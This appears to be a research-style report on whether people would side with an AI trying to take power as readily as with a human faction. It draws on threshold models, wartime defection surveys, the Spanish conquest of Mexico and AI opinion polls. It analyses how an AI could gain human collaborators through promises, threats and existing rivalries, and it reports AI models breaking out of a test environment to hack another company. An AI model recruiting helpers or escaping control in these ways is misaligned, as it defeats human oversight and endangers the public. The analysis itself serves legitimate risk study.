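# Would People Side with an AI as Readily as with a Human Faction?

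## Define the comparison between joining an AI and joining a human faction

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain power over human institutions and hold it against the wishes of most people. Some accounts of how this could happen give the AI human helpers, and some also assume that people would go over to the AI once it looked likely to win, as people have gone over to armies, parties and usurpers. Those were all human factions, and it is an open question whether people would join an AI as readily. The answer affects estimates of how much human help such an AI could get.

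The comparison is between the chance of victory a person would require before joining an AI and the chance the same person would require before joining a human faction that offers the same terms. Some people might require near-certainty that the AI would win, or refuse to join it at any odds, out of loyalty to other humans. Others might weigh the AI's promises and threats as they would a human faction's, and require the same chance for both. Still others might accept a lower chance for the AI, perhaps because the human faction has a record of persecuting them and the AI has none. No experiment appears to have measured this difference directly, so the evidence has to come from similar cases.

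### Who counts as joining

In this comparison, a side is a contender for power that a person can knowingly help and expect something from. This excludes many of the people who might end up serving an AI. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of how AI systems mislead people, distinguishes two ways an AI could get humans to do its bidding: soft power, which works through appeal, prestige and persuasion (for example, AI companions or AI-led media campaigns), and hard power, which works through violence, threats and economic pressure. Someone who helps an AI because it has convinced him that he is working for a charity has not chosen a side. Neither has someone who gives in to immediate force, but a person who joins because he fears what the winner will do to those who stayed out belongs in the comparison, because he is betting on who will win.

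The comparison also excludes people who side with an AI out of conviction. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) calls people who side with AI against human interests "AI collaborationists", and quotes a speaker who would have humanity "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Someone with that view wants the AI to win and would support it whatever its odds. The paper also applies the term to AI specialists who make large sums by replacing other people's livelihoods, but they serve companies and customers, not an AI seeking power for itself.

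This report is about joining an AI that acts autonomously. If a dictator or a company directs the system, whoever joins it is joining a human faction that has an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) draws a similar distinction in an experiment where human players appear to their opponents either as autonomous AI agents or as AI delegates acting for a human. The paper's hypothesis was that the delegates would fare better.

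### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed that people join a movement at different points, adapting the idea from Thomas Schelling's work on why people leave a neighbourhood. In his running example, a riot, a person's threshold is the share of the group he would have to see join before he joined himself. At that point, the benefits as he sees them begin to exceed the costs. An instigator has a threshold of zero. Respectable citizens with a lot to lose from arrest may have thresholds of 80 or 90 per cent, and Granovetter gave 100 per cent to those who would not join under any circumstances. Two people can have the same threshold for different reasons, so no one's politics can be inferred from the threshold alone.

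Granovetter's main concern was how thresholds add up. According to Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models Revised*, he shifted attention from the average level of interest in a collective act to its distribution. In his example of a hundred-person crowd, changing one person's threshold is enough to stop a riot. People's average reluctance to join an AI would therefore be a poor guide to how many ended up joining.

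The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, carried the idea over to revolutions and added the ingredient that matters most here. In his model a person publicly backs either the government or the opposition, and privately holds a preference x somewhere between 0 (wholly for the government) and 1 (wholly for the opposition). He gains from his public stand in two ways. Other people reward him for it, and they reward him more the larger the share S he expects to find on that side; Kuran writes these rewards as F(S) for the opposition and f(1 − S) for the government. He also gains from integrity, N, which is greatest when his public stand matches his private view. Setting the two totals against each other, he goes over to the opposition when

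F(S) − f(1 − S) > N(1 − x) − N(x).

The left side is the extra reward for switching. The right side is his loss of integrity from switching, which is large for a convinced supporter of the government (x near 0).

Kuran contrasted this with an earlier theory of Gordon Tullock's, which gives no weight to integrity. In Tullock's theory, a citizen switches sides as soon as the rewards favour it, even if he considers the revolutionary programme an abomination. Kuran thought the Iranian revolution of 1978–79 was evidence against this. Many of the Shah's supporters went over to Ayatollah Khomeini as the Shah's defeat became more probable, but they did not all switch at once, and some held out at great danger to themselves even after he had fallen. On Kuran's account, those who privately preferred the Shah most held out longest. He uses the case to illustrate his model and does not test it against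 data on individuals, so it supports the idea that integrity makes people reluctant to switch but does not show how strongly.

### A rule for the threshold

Granovetter and Kuran both measure the threshold in numbers of supporters. The question about AI concerns a person's belief about who will win, so from here on, except in discussions of crowd models, "threshold" means the lowest believed chance of victory at which a person joins a side. The following rule is a simple illustration of this definition, made for this comparison with invented numbers. Neither author proposed it.

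Suppose a person must either join a side or stay out. Let B be what joining adds if the side wins: the post, the money or the safety that those who stayed out do not get. Let C be what joining costs if the side loses, such as prison or the loss of a career. Let K be the identity cost, which is what joining costs the person in loyalty, self-respect and revulsion, whoever wins. If he puts the chance of victory at p, joining is worth

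p × B − (1 − p) × C − K

to him, compared with staying out. He joins when this is above zero, which happens when

p > (C + K) / (B + C).

With B and C both at 10 and no identity cost (K = 0), he joins if his side's chance of winning is above 0.5. That threshold rises to 0.6 when K is 2 and to 0.8 when K is 6. It reaches 1 when K is 10, and from that point he never joins, because even certain victory would leave him no better off.

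| Identity cost K | Threshold when B = C = 10 | Threshold when B = C = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.575 |
| 10 | never joins | 0.625 |

B covers only what joining itself adds, and leaves out whatever good or harm the side's victory would do to everybody. Kuran likewise takes the coming order as given, on the ground that one person's support hardly affects the outcome. A person can therefore dread an AI's victory and still have a large B, if he thinks the AI will look after its helpers. The simplification fails for the few people whose help might decide the matter, such as someone who controls the computers the AI needs, because they would have to weigh the outcome too.

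If an AI and a human rival offer the same B and carry the same C, the gap between their two thresholds is the difference in their identity costs, K, divided by B + C. If K is 2 for the human rival and 6 for the AI, the gap is 4/20, or 20 percentage points, at the lower stakes and 5 points at the higher ones. So a reluctance that looks large in a game played for a few dollars could become negligible when the prize is survival, provided K stays constant as the stakes rise. K may well increase, since betraying one's neighbours in a war is more serious than shortchanging a stranger in a laboratory. The rule also assumes that a large enough B always outweighs K, which may not be true of people who refuse on principle.

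In practice B and C could also differ, most obviously if people doubt that an AI would keep its word. Holding them equal isolates the question of whether it matters that the AI isn't human. The three possible answers are then that K is larger for the AI, about the same, or smaller.

### Where identity cost comes from

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979), is the best-known account of why people should find it hard to leave their own group. It defines social identity as the parts of a person's self-image that come from the categories he sees himself as belonging to. People want to think well of themselves and so of their own group, the ingroup, and they do this largely by comparing it favourably with another group, an outgroup. The theory grew out of experiments in *Social categorization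 and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971), which looked for discrimination that neither self-interest nor old hostility could explain. Participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, and were then told privately which randomly assigned group they were in. Each then divided money between pairs of anonymous others. Participants favoured their own group, and often accepted less money for it to widen its lead over the other, although many of their choices also leaned towards fairness.

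The result has held up fairly well. *Minimal Group Effect*, a teaching chapter on these experiments by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 2025 study that found ingroup favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though in varying strength. The chapter also summarises a 2017 meta-analysis, which found that favouritism grew when experimenters gave group members a sense of common fate or led them to see the outgroup as immoral. An AI trying to take power might create both conditions.

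Researchers disagree more about what the experiments measure. Early critics suggested that participants were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that few participants had guessed the hypothesis and that those few did not always conform to it. *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity* (Deschrijver and Ramsey, 2025) presents a more serious challenge. In its seven preregistered experiments with more than 1,400 people, participants divided resources unequally even when there were no groups. It was enough that another individual had made a different choice from their own. In the University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual random differences* (2025), Ramsey suggested that noticing a difference sets off a conflict signal in the brain and some negative emotion. If that is right, some of what looks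 like loyalty to a group is a milder distaste for disagreement, which an AI that agreed with a person would not provoke.

Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, used the same procedure with 500 Americans, half of whom divided resources with an AI agent in mind and half with a human. The researchers had predicted harsher treatment of the AI. Participants favoured whichever agent had made the same dot estimate as they had, and did so about equally in both conditions: on a scale from −12 to 12, the difference was 0.047 (interval −0.52 to 0.606). The researchers acknowledge that the setting may have hidden people's attitudes, since the instructions for the two conditions differed only in the words "human" and "AI agent". All of these experiments differ greatly from a struggle for power, because participants handed out small sums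 to strangers without risking anything or betraying anyone.

To compare an AI with a human faction, it helps to divide K into three parts, because being nonhuman affects each part differently.

One is loyalty to other people, together with fear of what they will do to someone who deserts them. Tajfel and Turner observe that sanctions against changing sides are powerful, and that being called a traitor is more disgraceful the more intense the conflict. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif had put boys into rival groups at a holiday camp, and Tajfel and Turner doubt that any of them would have changed sides, even those with friends in the other group. To avoid counting the same punishment twice, we distinguish punishments that depend on who wins from those that don't. If the old side wins and jails a deserter, that belongs in C, but if his family stops speaking to him whichever side wins, that belongs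 in K. This deterrent exists with human factions too. It might be stronger with an AI, because more people would count the deserter as a traitor, and it might also be harder to offset. Kuran notes that the members of a movement give each other camaraderie and support, and an AI's early followers would have few comrades.

Another part is the person's sense of himself as human. It could affect him even when nobody else knows what he has done. It makes no difference to a choice between two human factions, since joining either leaves him on a human side, so it matters only when one side is an AI. How much it matters depends on whether people feel they belong to humanity as a group, which is studied in research on panhumanism, or identification with all human beings as one group. Social identity theory gives no simple prediction here. Tajfel and Turner hold that people compete for standing with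 groups they find comparable to their own. In one of Turner's experiments, with 144 students, discussion groups showed more bias against a similar rival than against a dissimilar one when the difference in ability between them was fixed. By that reasoning, a very alien AI might provoke less rivalry than a nearly human one. A person who is unhappy with his own group can sometimes move into a better-placed one and be accepted there, but he cannot become an AI by joining one.

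The remaining part is disgust at the AI or faction itself. Someone who cares little for other people might still find it repellent to take orders from a machine, even if nobody else would know. People can also feel this disgust towards a human faction, such as one that tortures its prisoners.

As an invented example, suppose that a person's identity cost for joining either contender includes 2 for loyalty, and that joining the AI adds 3 because he thinks of himself as human and 1 for disgust. His identity cost is then 2 for the human rival and 6 for the AI, which at B = C = 10 again gives thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8. If the human rival is instead a militia that has killed members of his family, and his identity cost for joining it is 9, his threshold for the militia is 0.95 and he would join the AI first. Tajfel and Turner record a less extreme pattern, in which members of subordinate groups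 often disparaged their own group and thought well of the dominant one, although this was already changing by the 1970s. Any estimate of the extra reluctance to join an AI has to specify which human faction the AI is compared with.

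## Set a baseline from people who changed sides between human groups

People are reluctant to join almost any rival group, so only the additional reluctance to join an AI would be due to its being an AI. Most of the evidence on how readily people join human rivals comes from civil wars and occupations, because ordinary people then have to choose between armed sides, sometimes at the risk of their lives.

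### Fighting against one's own group

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas uses the term "ethnic defection" for people who join an organisation opposed to the national aims of their own ethnic group and end up fighting other members of that group. In a 2008 article summarised by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, he found that two good predictors of ethnic defection were how much territory the authorities controlled and how much violence the insurgents had already committed.

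The first predictor fits his earlier work. In *The Logic of Violence*, Kalyvas (2006) distinguished people an armed actor fully controls, people it shares with a rival, and people beyond its reach. A villager who lives beside a government base can denounce an insurgent at fairly low risk. Where both sides operate, either may punish him and he cannot tell which will win, so Kalyvas expected him to avoid taking sides. In the threshold rule, control affects the chance of victory, p, and the punishment for backing the wrong side, C. Changes in these could lead a man to switch sides even if his identity cost, K, stayed the same.

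Violence by insurgents can also affect K. If insurgents kill a man's brother, he may feel that he no longer owes their cause anything. GSDRC lists among the article's lessons that people's goals and grievances can change during a war, and that researchers should study how war changes identities as well as how identities cause war. A person's K on the first day of a conflict may therefore be a poor guide to his K in its third year.

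Staniland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, studied Sunni insurgents in Iraq who joined forces with the state, and then tested his explanation on Kashmir and Sri Lanka. He attributes much of the switching to lethal competition between insurgent factions, which he calls "fratricidal flipping". Men who had taken up arms for their ethnic group presumably began with a high K for joining the state. But once a rival faction of their own people was trying to kill them, joining the state could help them survive. With stakes that high, even a large K raises the threshold only a little.

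The rate of ethnic defection is harder to estimate. Scholars study these wars partly because people defected in them, so we cannot use the cases to estimate a rate for civil wars in general. Nor can we infer a group's average K from its defectors, since those who found it easiest to leave would go first. Staniland's cases do show that ethnicity alone cannot explain defection, since some groups in Kashmir and Sri Lanka changed sides and others did not.

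### Harm by insiders and by outsiders

Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, surveyed men in 204 villages in five mostly Pashtun provinces of Afghanistan to study how group membership affects people's judgements of the armed sides. The Taliban, a mostly Pashtun movement, were fighting the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition. More than nine in ten respondents were Pashtun, and for them the Taliban were roughly the ingroup and ISAF the outgroup.

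Asking people in a war zone which side they support is dangerous and tends to produce false answers, especially when neighbours are listening, so the researchers used endorsement experiments. Each man gave his opinion of four reforms, such as building new prisons to relieve overcrowding. A random third heard the proposals with no sponsor named, a third were told that the Taliban backed them, and a third were told that foreign forces did. Both sides had in fact backed all four. If the men told of Taliban backing liked a proposal more than the men told of no sponsor, the researchers counted the difference as support for the Taliban, and no respondent had to reveal his own allegiance.

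The 2011 working paper *Support for Combattants* reports a survey in which 2,754 of the 3,097 men approached took part. In the previous year, ISAF had harmed 37 per cent of them or their families, and the Taliban had harmed 33 per cent. Men whom ISAF had harmed supported the Taliban much more and ISAF much less. Men whom the Taliban had harmed supported the Taliban slightly less and showed no clear change in their support for ISAF. The paper estimates the asymmetry at 0.42 standard deviations, with a wide 95 per cent interval that nearly reaches zero (0.03 to 0.81). On this scale, an effect of 1 means that an endorsement shifts a man's position by one standard deviation of respondents' own views on reform.

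The pattern also depended on a man's tribe. In tribes that had publicly declared for the Taliban, men whom the Taliban had harmed supported the movement more than men they had not harmed. Harm by ISAF made no difference to support for the Taliban in those tribes, where it was already high, but raised it considerably among men from other tribes. The effect of ISAF's violence differed by 0.61 standard deviations between the two groups. Respondents also rated how often each side took care to avoid killing civilians, from 0 (never) to 3 (always), and gave ISAF an average of 0.56 and the Taliban 1.92. According to the working paper, the Taliban killed about 2,080 civilians in 2010 and ISAF about 440. Writing for a general audience, Lyall, Blair and Imai (2014) concluded that the Taliban had far more latitude to harm civilians than ISAF did.

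Compensation seemed to repair the damage. Men whom ISAF had harmed and then approached with compensation were about as favourable to ISAF as men it had not harmed. But ISAF had approached only 16 per cent of its victims, and probably chose those most likely to accept. The Taliban had approached over 60 per cent of theirs.

In *Hearts and Minds in Afghanistan*, a summary of the study, Hanson points out that the causation might run the other way. The two sides may have harmed different kinds of people, or villagers may have blamed whichever side they already opposed. He thinks the researchers provide substantial evidence against both possibilities but cannot exclude them. Expressing support in a survey is also a much weaker commitment than joining. The result still matters for K, because it suggests that the same injury discourages people from joining an outsider more than from staying with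 their own group. If people saw an AI as an outsider, its early mistakes and cruelties might lose it more support than a human faction's would.

### Informing for an occupier

A second Afghan survey comes closer to measuring a decision to help one side. In 2010 ISAF and the Afghan security forces set up the Guardians of Peace programme, which invited civilians to report insurgents and illegal militias by telephone or at a nearby base, and paid for useful tips. Civilians who gave tips were secretly collaborating with a foreign army and the government it supported.

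Lyall, Shiraito and Imai, in *Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing* (2015), asked 2,700 Pashtun and Tajik men in 100 villages about the programme. Pashtuns are Afghanistan's largest ethnic group and Tajiks the second largest. The researchers randomly varied whether an ISAF spokesman, a Pashtun police official or a Tajik police official recommended the programme to each man. They then asked whether he would call the number, whether he believed callers would stay anonymous, and whether he would report suspicious activity at a police post. They asked separately about Taliban retaliation.

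Most men were unwilling. The median Pashtun said he would not take part, and the median Tajik said he was unlikely to. Tajiks were at least three times as likely as Pashtuns to say they were certain to support the programme. Since the Taliban were mostly Pashtun, Pashtun informants would usually have been betraying members of their own group, while Tajik informants would not. But Tajiks also had harsh memories of Taliban rule, so loyalty does not explain the whole difference. The experiment varied which official would receive the tip, but not whom the tip was about.

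A recommendation from a Tajik official raised Tajiks' support substantially compared with one from ISAF, while a recommendation from a Pashtun official hardly raised it. Among Tajiks who had suffered harm, the estimated probability of informing was about 5 per cent with a Pashtun official and about 20 per cent with a Tajik one. Pashtuns also preferred an official from their own group, but only modestly. The researchers suggest that Tajiks' smaller numbers and past treatment by the Taliban made them more wary, and that tribal divisions weakened Pashtuns' sense of being one group.

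The survey results are evidence against the idea that people simply follow power or money. Men in villages under Taliban control were no less willing to inform than men elsewhere, and men in contested villages were no different, contrary to what Kalyvas's account predicts. Villages that had received development grants showed no more support than those that had not. Poor men were no more willing than better-off men, and 70 per cent of the poorest Pashtuns said they would not take part when a Tajik official recommended it.

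These are statements of willingness, though, and Kalyvas's argument is about what people do. Someone may be willing to inform and still wait until soldiers are close enough to protect them.

It is also unclear how much of the Tajik preference is identity cost. Lyall and colleagues argue that people use shared ethnicity to judge quickly whom they can trust, particularly when someone promises to keep their names secret. A Tajik who fears that a Pashtun policeman will give him away has a higher C, even if he would feel no shame at working with him. The estimate of 5 against 20 per cent also averages over the question about anonymity, so it reflects trust as well as loyalty. The researchers cite a related argument by the political scientist T. David Mason that prior attachments such as ethnicity affect how large a reward people demand for helping an outsider. In that view, identity works like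 K in the threshold rule, as a cost that a large enough reward could cover.

It is uncertain whether rewards do cover it. *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (Lyall, Zhou and Imai, 2020) reports a randomised trial of cash and vocational training among 2,597 young people in Kandahar whom the researchers considered at risk. Training improved their livelihoods modestly and had little effect on which side they supported. Cash did not raise their incomes. The trial therefore cannot show what a large, lasting reward would achieve, let alone protection from death.

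### The Tlaxcalans and the Spaniards

ISAF soldiers were foreign, but Afghans had known foreign armies before. The Spaniards who landed in Mexico in 1519 were much stranger to the people they met, and still found allies. The most important were the Tlaxcalans, whose small state in the central highlands had held out against the Aztec empire that surrounded it.

The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards for several weeks, then made peace and marched with them against Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. They had been at war with the Aztecs for decades, and an embargo had cut them off from salt and cotton. By their own later account, Cortés promised them exemption from tribute and a share of the gains. They and other Indigenous allies supplied most of the army that took Tenochtitlan in 1521.

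The Tlaxcalans' loyalty in the middle of the war is the most informative part of the case. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed many of them. The Tlaxcalans took in the survivors, even though Cortés's chances of winning had just fallen sharply. If they had joined him only because they expected him to win, they had good reason to leave him then. They may still have thought the Spaniards worth backing, or thought that the Aztecs would punish them whatever they did.

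The Tlaxcalans dealt with the Spaniards much as they would have dealt with a powerful neighbour. They negotiated terms, and their lords gave daughters to Spanish captains to seal the alliance. They had killed Spaniards and their horses in battle, so they knew that both could die. Many historians, including Camilla Townsend, now reject the popular story that Indigenous people submitted because they took the Spaniards for gods, and point out that it took shape in accounts from decades after the conquest.

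We should treat the details with caution. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire*, an essay in a student history journal, notes that Spanish authors presented the conquest as a just war and made the native population seem exotic and childlike. Cortés also had reason to make his allies look more devoted than they were. Tlaxcalan accounts have the opposite bias, because their writers wanted the Spanish crown to reward them for their services. We therefore have much better evidence of what Tlaxcalans did than of how they felt about it.

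The Tlaxcalans probably didn't think they were betraying anybody. Europeans brought the category "Indian" with them. The Tlaxcalans belonged to Tlaxcala, and the Aztecs were its enemies. They stayed loyal to their own people by joining the Spaniards, so the loyalty part of K was close to zero, however odd they found the strangers.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), a researcher who forecasts AI development, responded to the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He pointed to the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru and the Portuguese capture of ports around the Indian Ocean under Afonso de Albuquerque. In each case, a small group with some advantage in technology and strategy defeated much larger societies with the help of local allies. He warned that he was not a historian and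 that a few cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read more history and that his overall opinion had not changed.

The cases support his point about power. They show that a small, foreign contender can win allies by exploiting existing quarrels, and that those allies need not like it or understand it well. They are weaker evidence on the question of identity, because the Spaniards were human. A Tlaxcalan lord could have grandchildren with Spanish fathers, and could guess what the Spaniards wanted (gold, land, rank and converts) from what men generally want. The Spaniards also needed their allies to win, which gave them a reason to keep some of their promises. An AI might have no such reason.

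Another difference is that Tlaxcalans in 1519 had no larger group to betray, whereas a person who joined an AI against other humans might well feel that he had crossed a line between "us" and "them". But the analogy could still hold for someone who, like a Tlaxcalan, cared most about a smaller group and saw the AI as a way to defeat that group's old enemy. We cannot learn from the conquests which attitude would be more common.

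### The size of K between human groups

The Tajik figures allow a rough estimate under some strong assumptions. Suppose that a man informs when he thinks the government's chance of winning is above his threshold, and that the gap between the two follows a bell curve across men with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A fall from 20 to 5 per cent in the share of men willing to inform then corresponds to a rise of about 16 points in the average threshold, or about 3.2 in K if B and C are each 10. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the threshold would rise by about 8 points and K by about 1.6. No one has measured the standard deviation, so both values are arbitrary.

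Even on these assumptions, the figure is probably too high for identity cost alone, because some of the Tajiks' reluctance came from distrust of the Pashtun official's promises. The Tajiks were also the group with the strongest bias, and the Pashtun preference was much weaker. But informing is secret. A man who openly joined an outsider's army would also have to face his family and neighbours, so his K would probably be higher.

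For most people choosing between ordinary human groups, then, K seems large enough to matter at moderate stakes but small enough for fear, revenge or the prospect of survival to outweigh it. Iraqi insurgents changed sides when their own side became deadlier than the state. The Tlaxcalans had little K to overcome, and K can be lower for siding with a foreigner than for siding with a hated neighbour.

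The Tajik results also suggest that K need not rise steadily with how foreign a side is. Tajiks rated the programme only slightly better when a Pashtun recommended it than when ISAF did, although the Pashtun was a fellow Afghan and the ISAF spokesman represented a foreign army. If people mostly ask whether someone is one of their own, an AI might face about the same K as any other outsider. Among people like the harmed Tajiks, support for an AI also couldn't fall much below support for a human outsider, because only about one in twenty would inform through a Pashtun official.

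## Check whether people see an AI as a party with aims of its own

The Tlaxcalans could bargain with the Spaniards because they knew the Spaniards wanted something. People may not think of an AI as having aims of its own. Some may see it as an instrument, like a search engine, and so see nobody to side with. Others may see it as the agent of the company that built it, and think that helping it means helping the company, which is a human faction. So the question of whether people are more reluctant to side with an AI than with a human faction arises only for those who see the AI as having its own aims.

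### Agency and experience

Psychologists use the term "mind attribution" for crediting something with mental capacities. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the mental capacities of characters including a baby, a frog, a sociable robot and God. The answers varied mainly along two dimensions, experience (the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear and pain) and agency (the capacity to plan, remember and control oneself). Respondents credited the baby with a lot of experience and little agency, and God with the reverse. They gave the robot a moderate amount of agency and almost no experience.

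In these results, desire fell under experience, so people might think a machine has considerable agency and still doubt that it wants anything. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, instead group desires with agency, and note that some studies have found more or fewer than two dimensions.

People can also treat a machine socially without thinking it has a mind. In the 1990s the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people applied social rules to ordinary desktop computers. In one experiment, participants rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if out of politeness. They generally denied that they would do this. Myers and Everett cite this research in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, alongside newer evidence that people form impressions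 of an AI's warmth and competence. Saying "please" to a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that someone thinks it has aims.

The computers in those experiments displayed prepared text. Language models can answer almost anything a person says, and can produce descriptions of their own preferences. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that one had developed subjective experience. Companies have since built agents, which use language models to carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its most capable models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) describes the debate that followed about how far such agents can act on their own.

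### What people credit AI with

Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The adults came from an online panel and matched the population on sex, age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 6 per cent of those who received the invitation took part.

For each of eight mental capacities, respondents gave the earliest year in which they thought it more than 50 per cent likely that an AI system would have it. They could answer 2024, 2034, 2100 or later, or never. The table shows the results in per cent, and the 2034 column includes those who answered 2024.

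| Capacity, and how the survey defined it | Public: by 2024 | Public: by 2034 | Public: never | Researchers: by 2024 | Researchers: never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (achieving goals in many environments) | 59 | 86 | 6 | 40 | 1 |
| Perception and awareness of the world | 25 | 62 | 18 | 41 | 2 |
| Subjective experience (experiences that feel like something) | 18 | 54 | 24 | 17 | 12 |
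| Motivation and action (having desires and acting on them) | 14 | 49 | 27 | 26 | 6 |
| Self-awareness | 11 | 42 | 31 | 8 | 14 |
| Free will (forming intentions and deciding freely) | 10 | 38 | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| Pleasure and pain | 6 | 28 | 47 | 11 | 21 |
| Emotions | 5 | 24 | 52 | 6 | 26 |

Most of the public thought AI could already achieve goals, but only about one in seven thought it had desires, and one in ten that it formed intentions. These answers make sense if people think of AI as they do a chess program, which pursues a goal its makers gave it. In answer to another question, 72 per cent of the 270 people asked about agency said it requires free will. By that standard, few of the public would have said that AI had agency in 2024.

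The survey later defined subjective experience more fully, mentioning pleasure and pain, and asked how likely it was that an AI already had it. The median answer was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among researchers. The averages were much higher, at 16 and 12 per cent, because a minority in each group thought it quite likely.

These answers depend partly on wording. Dreksler and colleagues found more scepticism when a question emphasised suffering or emotion, and they suggest that respondents may not understand terms such as "sentience" the way philosophers do. The survey also took place two years before the break-in at Hugging Face. More people may now credit AI with intentions, but no later survey appears to have repeated these questions.

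### Blame for the 2026 break-ins

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Hugging Face made a joint announcement. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, who thought the companies seemed to blame the model.

The polling firm YouGov asked Britons who bears most responsibility when an AI system gains unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during internal testing. Most, 56 per cent, chose the company that built and deployed the system. Another 14 per cent chose the researchers or engineers involved, 8 per cent the government or regulators, and 7 per cent the company whose systems the AI had entered, while 14 per cent did not know. These shares add up to 99 per cent, so hardly anyone can have blamed the AI itself, even if YouGov offered that answer.

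Respondents could name only one main culprit, so the question could not detect people who blamed both the AI and the company. It also measured responsibility, and people can hold an owner responsible for something that has aims of its own. If a dog bites a child, most people blame the owner without doubting that the dog meant to bite.

American polls suggest that many people think an AI could act on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own and harm people, and even more worried that humans will use AI to harm others. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. The extinction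 item referred to "the growth of AI", so it could cover both an AI that turns on people and people who misuse one.

About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Someone can want control over a dangerous machine, such as a reactor, without thinking it has aims. These polls therefore show that people take AI seriously as a source of harm, but are weaker evidence of whether they see it as a contender for power.

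If people blame an AI's harms on the company that made it, the AI might lose less support through its early cruelties than the coalition in Afghanistan lost through ISAF's violence. But people who see the AI as the company's agent may judge it by their opinion of the company. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans, which ended on 20 September, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. An AI that had visibly broken with its makers might escape that distrust.

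### Inferring good intentions from intelligence

Someone who sees an AI as a party with aims has to guess what those aims are. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom argue for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's intelligence is no guide to its goals, so a very intelligent AI might want almost anything. In nine preregistered studies with 3,895 mostly British participants, Myers and Everett investigated whether ordinary people think this way.

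In one design, participants read that experts had assessed the intelligence of either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI as extremely high or very low. In another, they read that a scientific breakthrough had suddenly made Tom or OmegaAI far more intelligent. They then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous the man or the AI would be. In an early pilot study, the intelligent AI had made a breakthrough in vaccine research, which may have made it look benevolent, so the later studies described intelligence in general terms.

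Participants expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was human or an AI. This expectation could be partly reasonable, because a more intelligent agent may understand moral rules better. Myers and Everett therefore ran further studies that defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals an agent has. These studies also separated moral competence (understanding what people consider wrong and predicting harm) from moral motivation (wanting to help, to be fair and to avoid harm). Participants expected greater intelligence to improve both. In a study of 362 people, the sudden increase in intelligence raised ratings of moral motivation by about 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom.

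The increase in intelligence also raised trust in the AI by 1.05 standard deviations, while trust in Tom barely changed. Participants trusted the human more overall, but in another study, participants trusted a highly intelligent AI about as much as the human.

The effect on perceived danger was less consistent. In the study of 362 people, the AI seemed slightly less dangerous (by 0.17 standard deviations) after it became more intelligent, while Tom seemed more dangerous. Other studies found no clear effect for the AI. When asked directly in the final study how the increase in intelligence would change the AI, participants expected it to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Myers and Everett suggest that people see a more intelligent AI as able to do more harm but less inclined to do it.

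Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*, reports an American poll from May and June 2026 that seems to point the other way. Three-quarters of respondents considered AI incapable of making ethical decisions. Both results could be right, because the poll asked about AI in general, whereas Myers and Everett measured how much an imaginary system gains from being more intelligent, and it could gain a lot from a low starting point. In one of their studies, participants credited the human with more moral motivation than the AI on average.

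If a person deciding whether to join believed that a cleverer AI is also kinder, this would raise B, because he would expect better treatment if the AI won. But an AI that was seizing power would give people other evidence about its values. In the studies where participants read about an agent's morality, that information affected their trust in an AI more than its intelligence did, so an AI with a reputation for ruthlessness would probably lose much of the advantage it gets from seeming clever.

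A ruthless AI might still attract more support than an equally ruthless human. Participants trusted an AI with low morality more than Tom with low morality. Myers and Everett suggest that people think an immoral AI fails to understand right and wrong, but suspect an immoral man of cruelty. If people felt the same about an AI and a warlord with similar records, they might join the AI at a lower chance of victory than they would require to join the warlord. But this extrapolates far from ratings of one fictional man, and the same participants might react differently to an AI that had killed people.

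### From an actor to a side

To treat an AI as a side, people have to believe that they can help it and that it will do something for them in return. Acting without permission is not enough, since a driverless lorry that runs out of control acts against its owner's wishes, but nobody could side with it.

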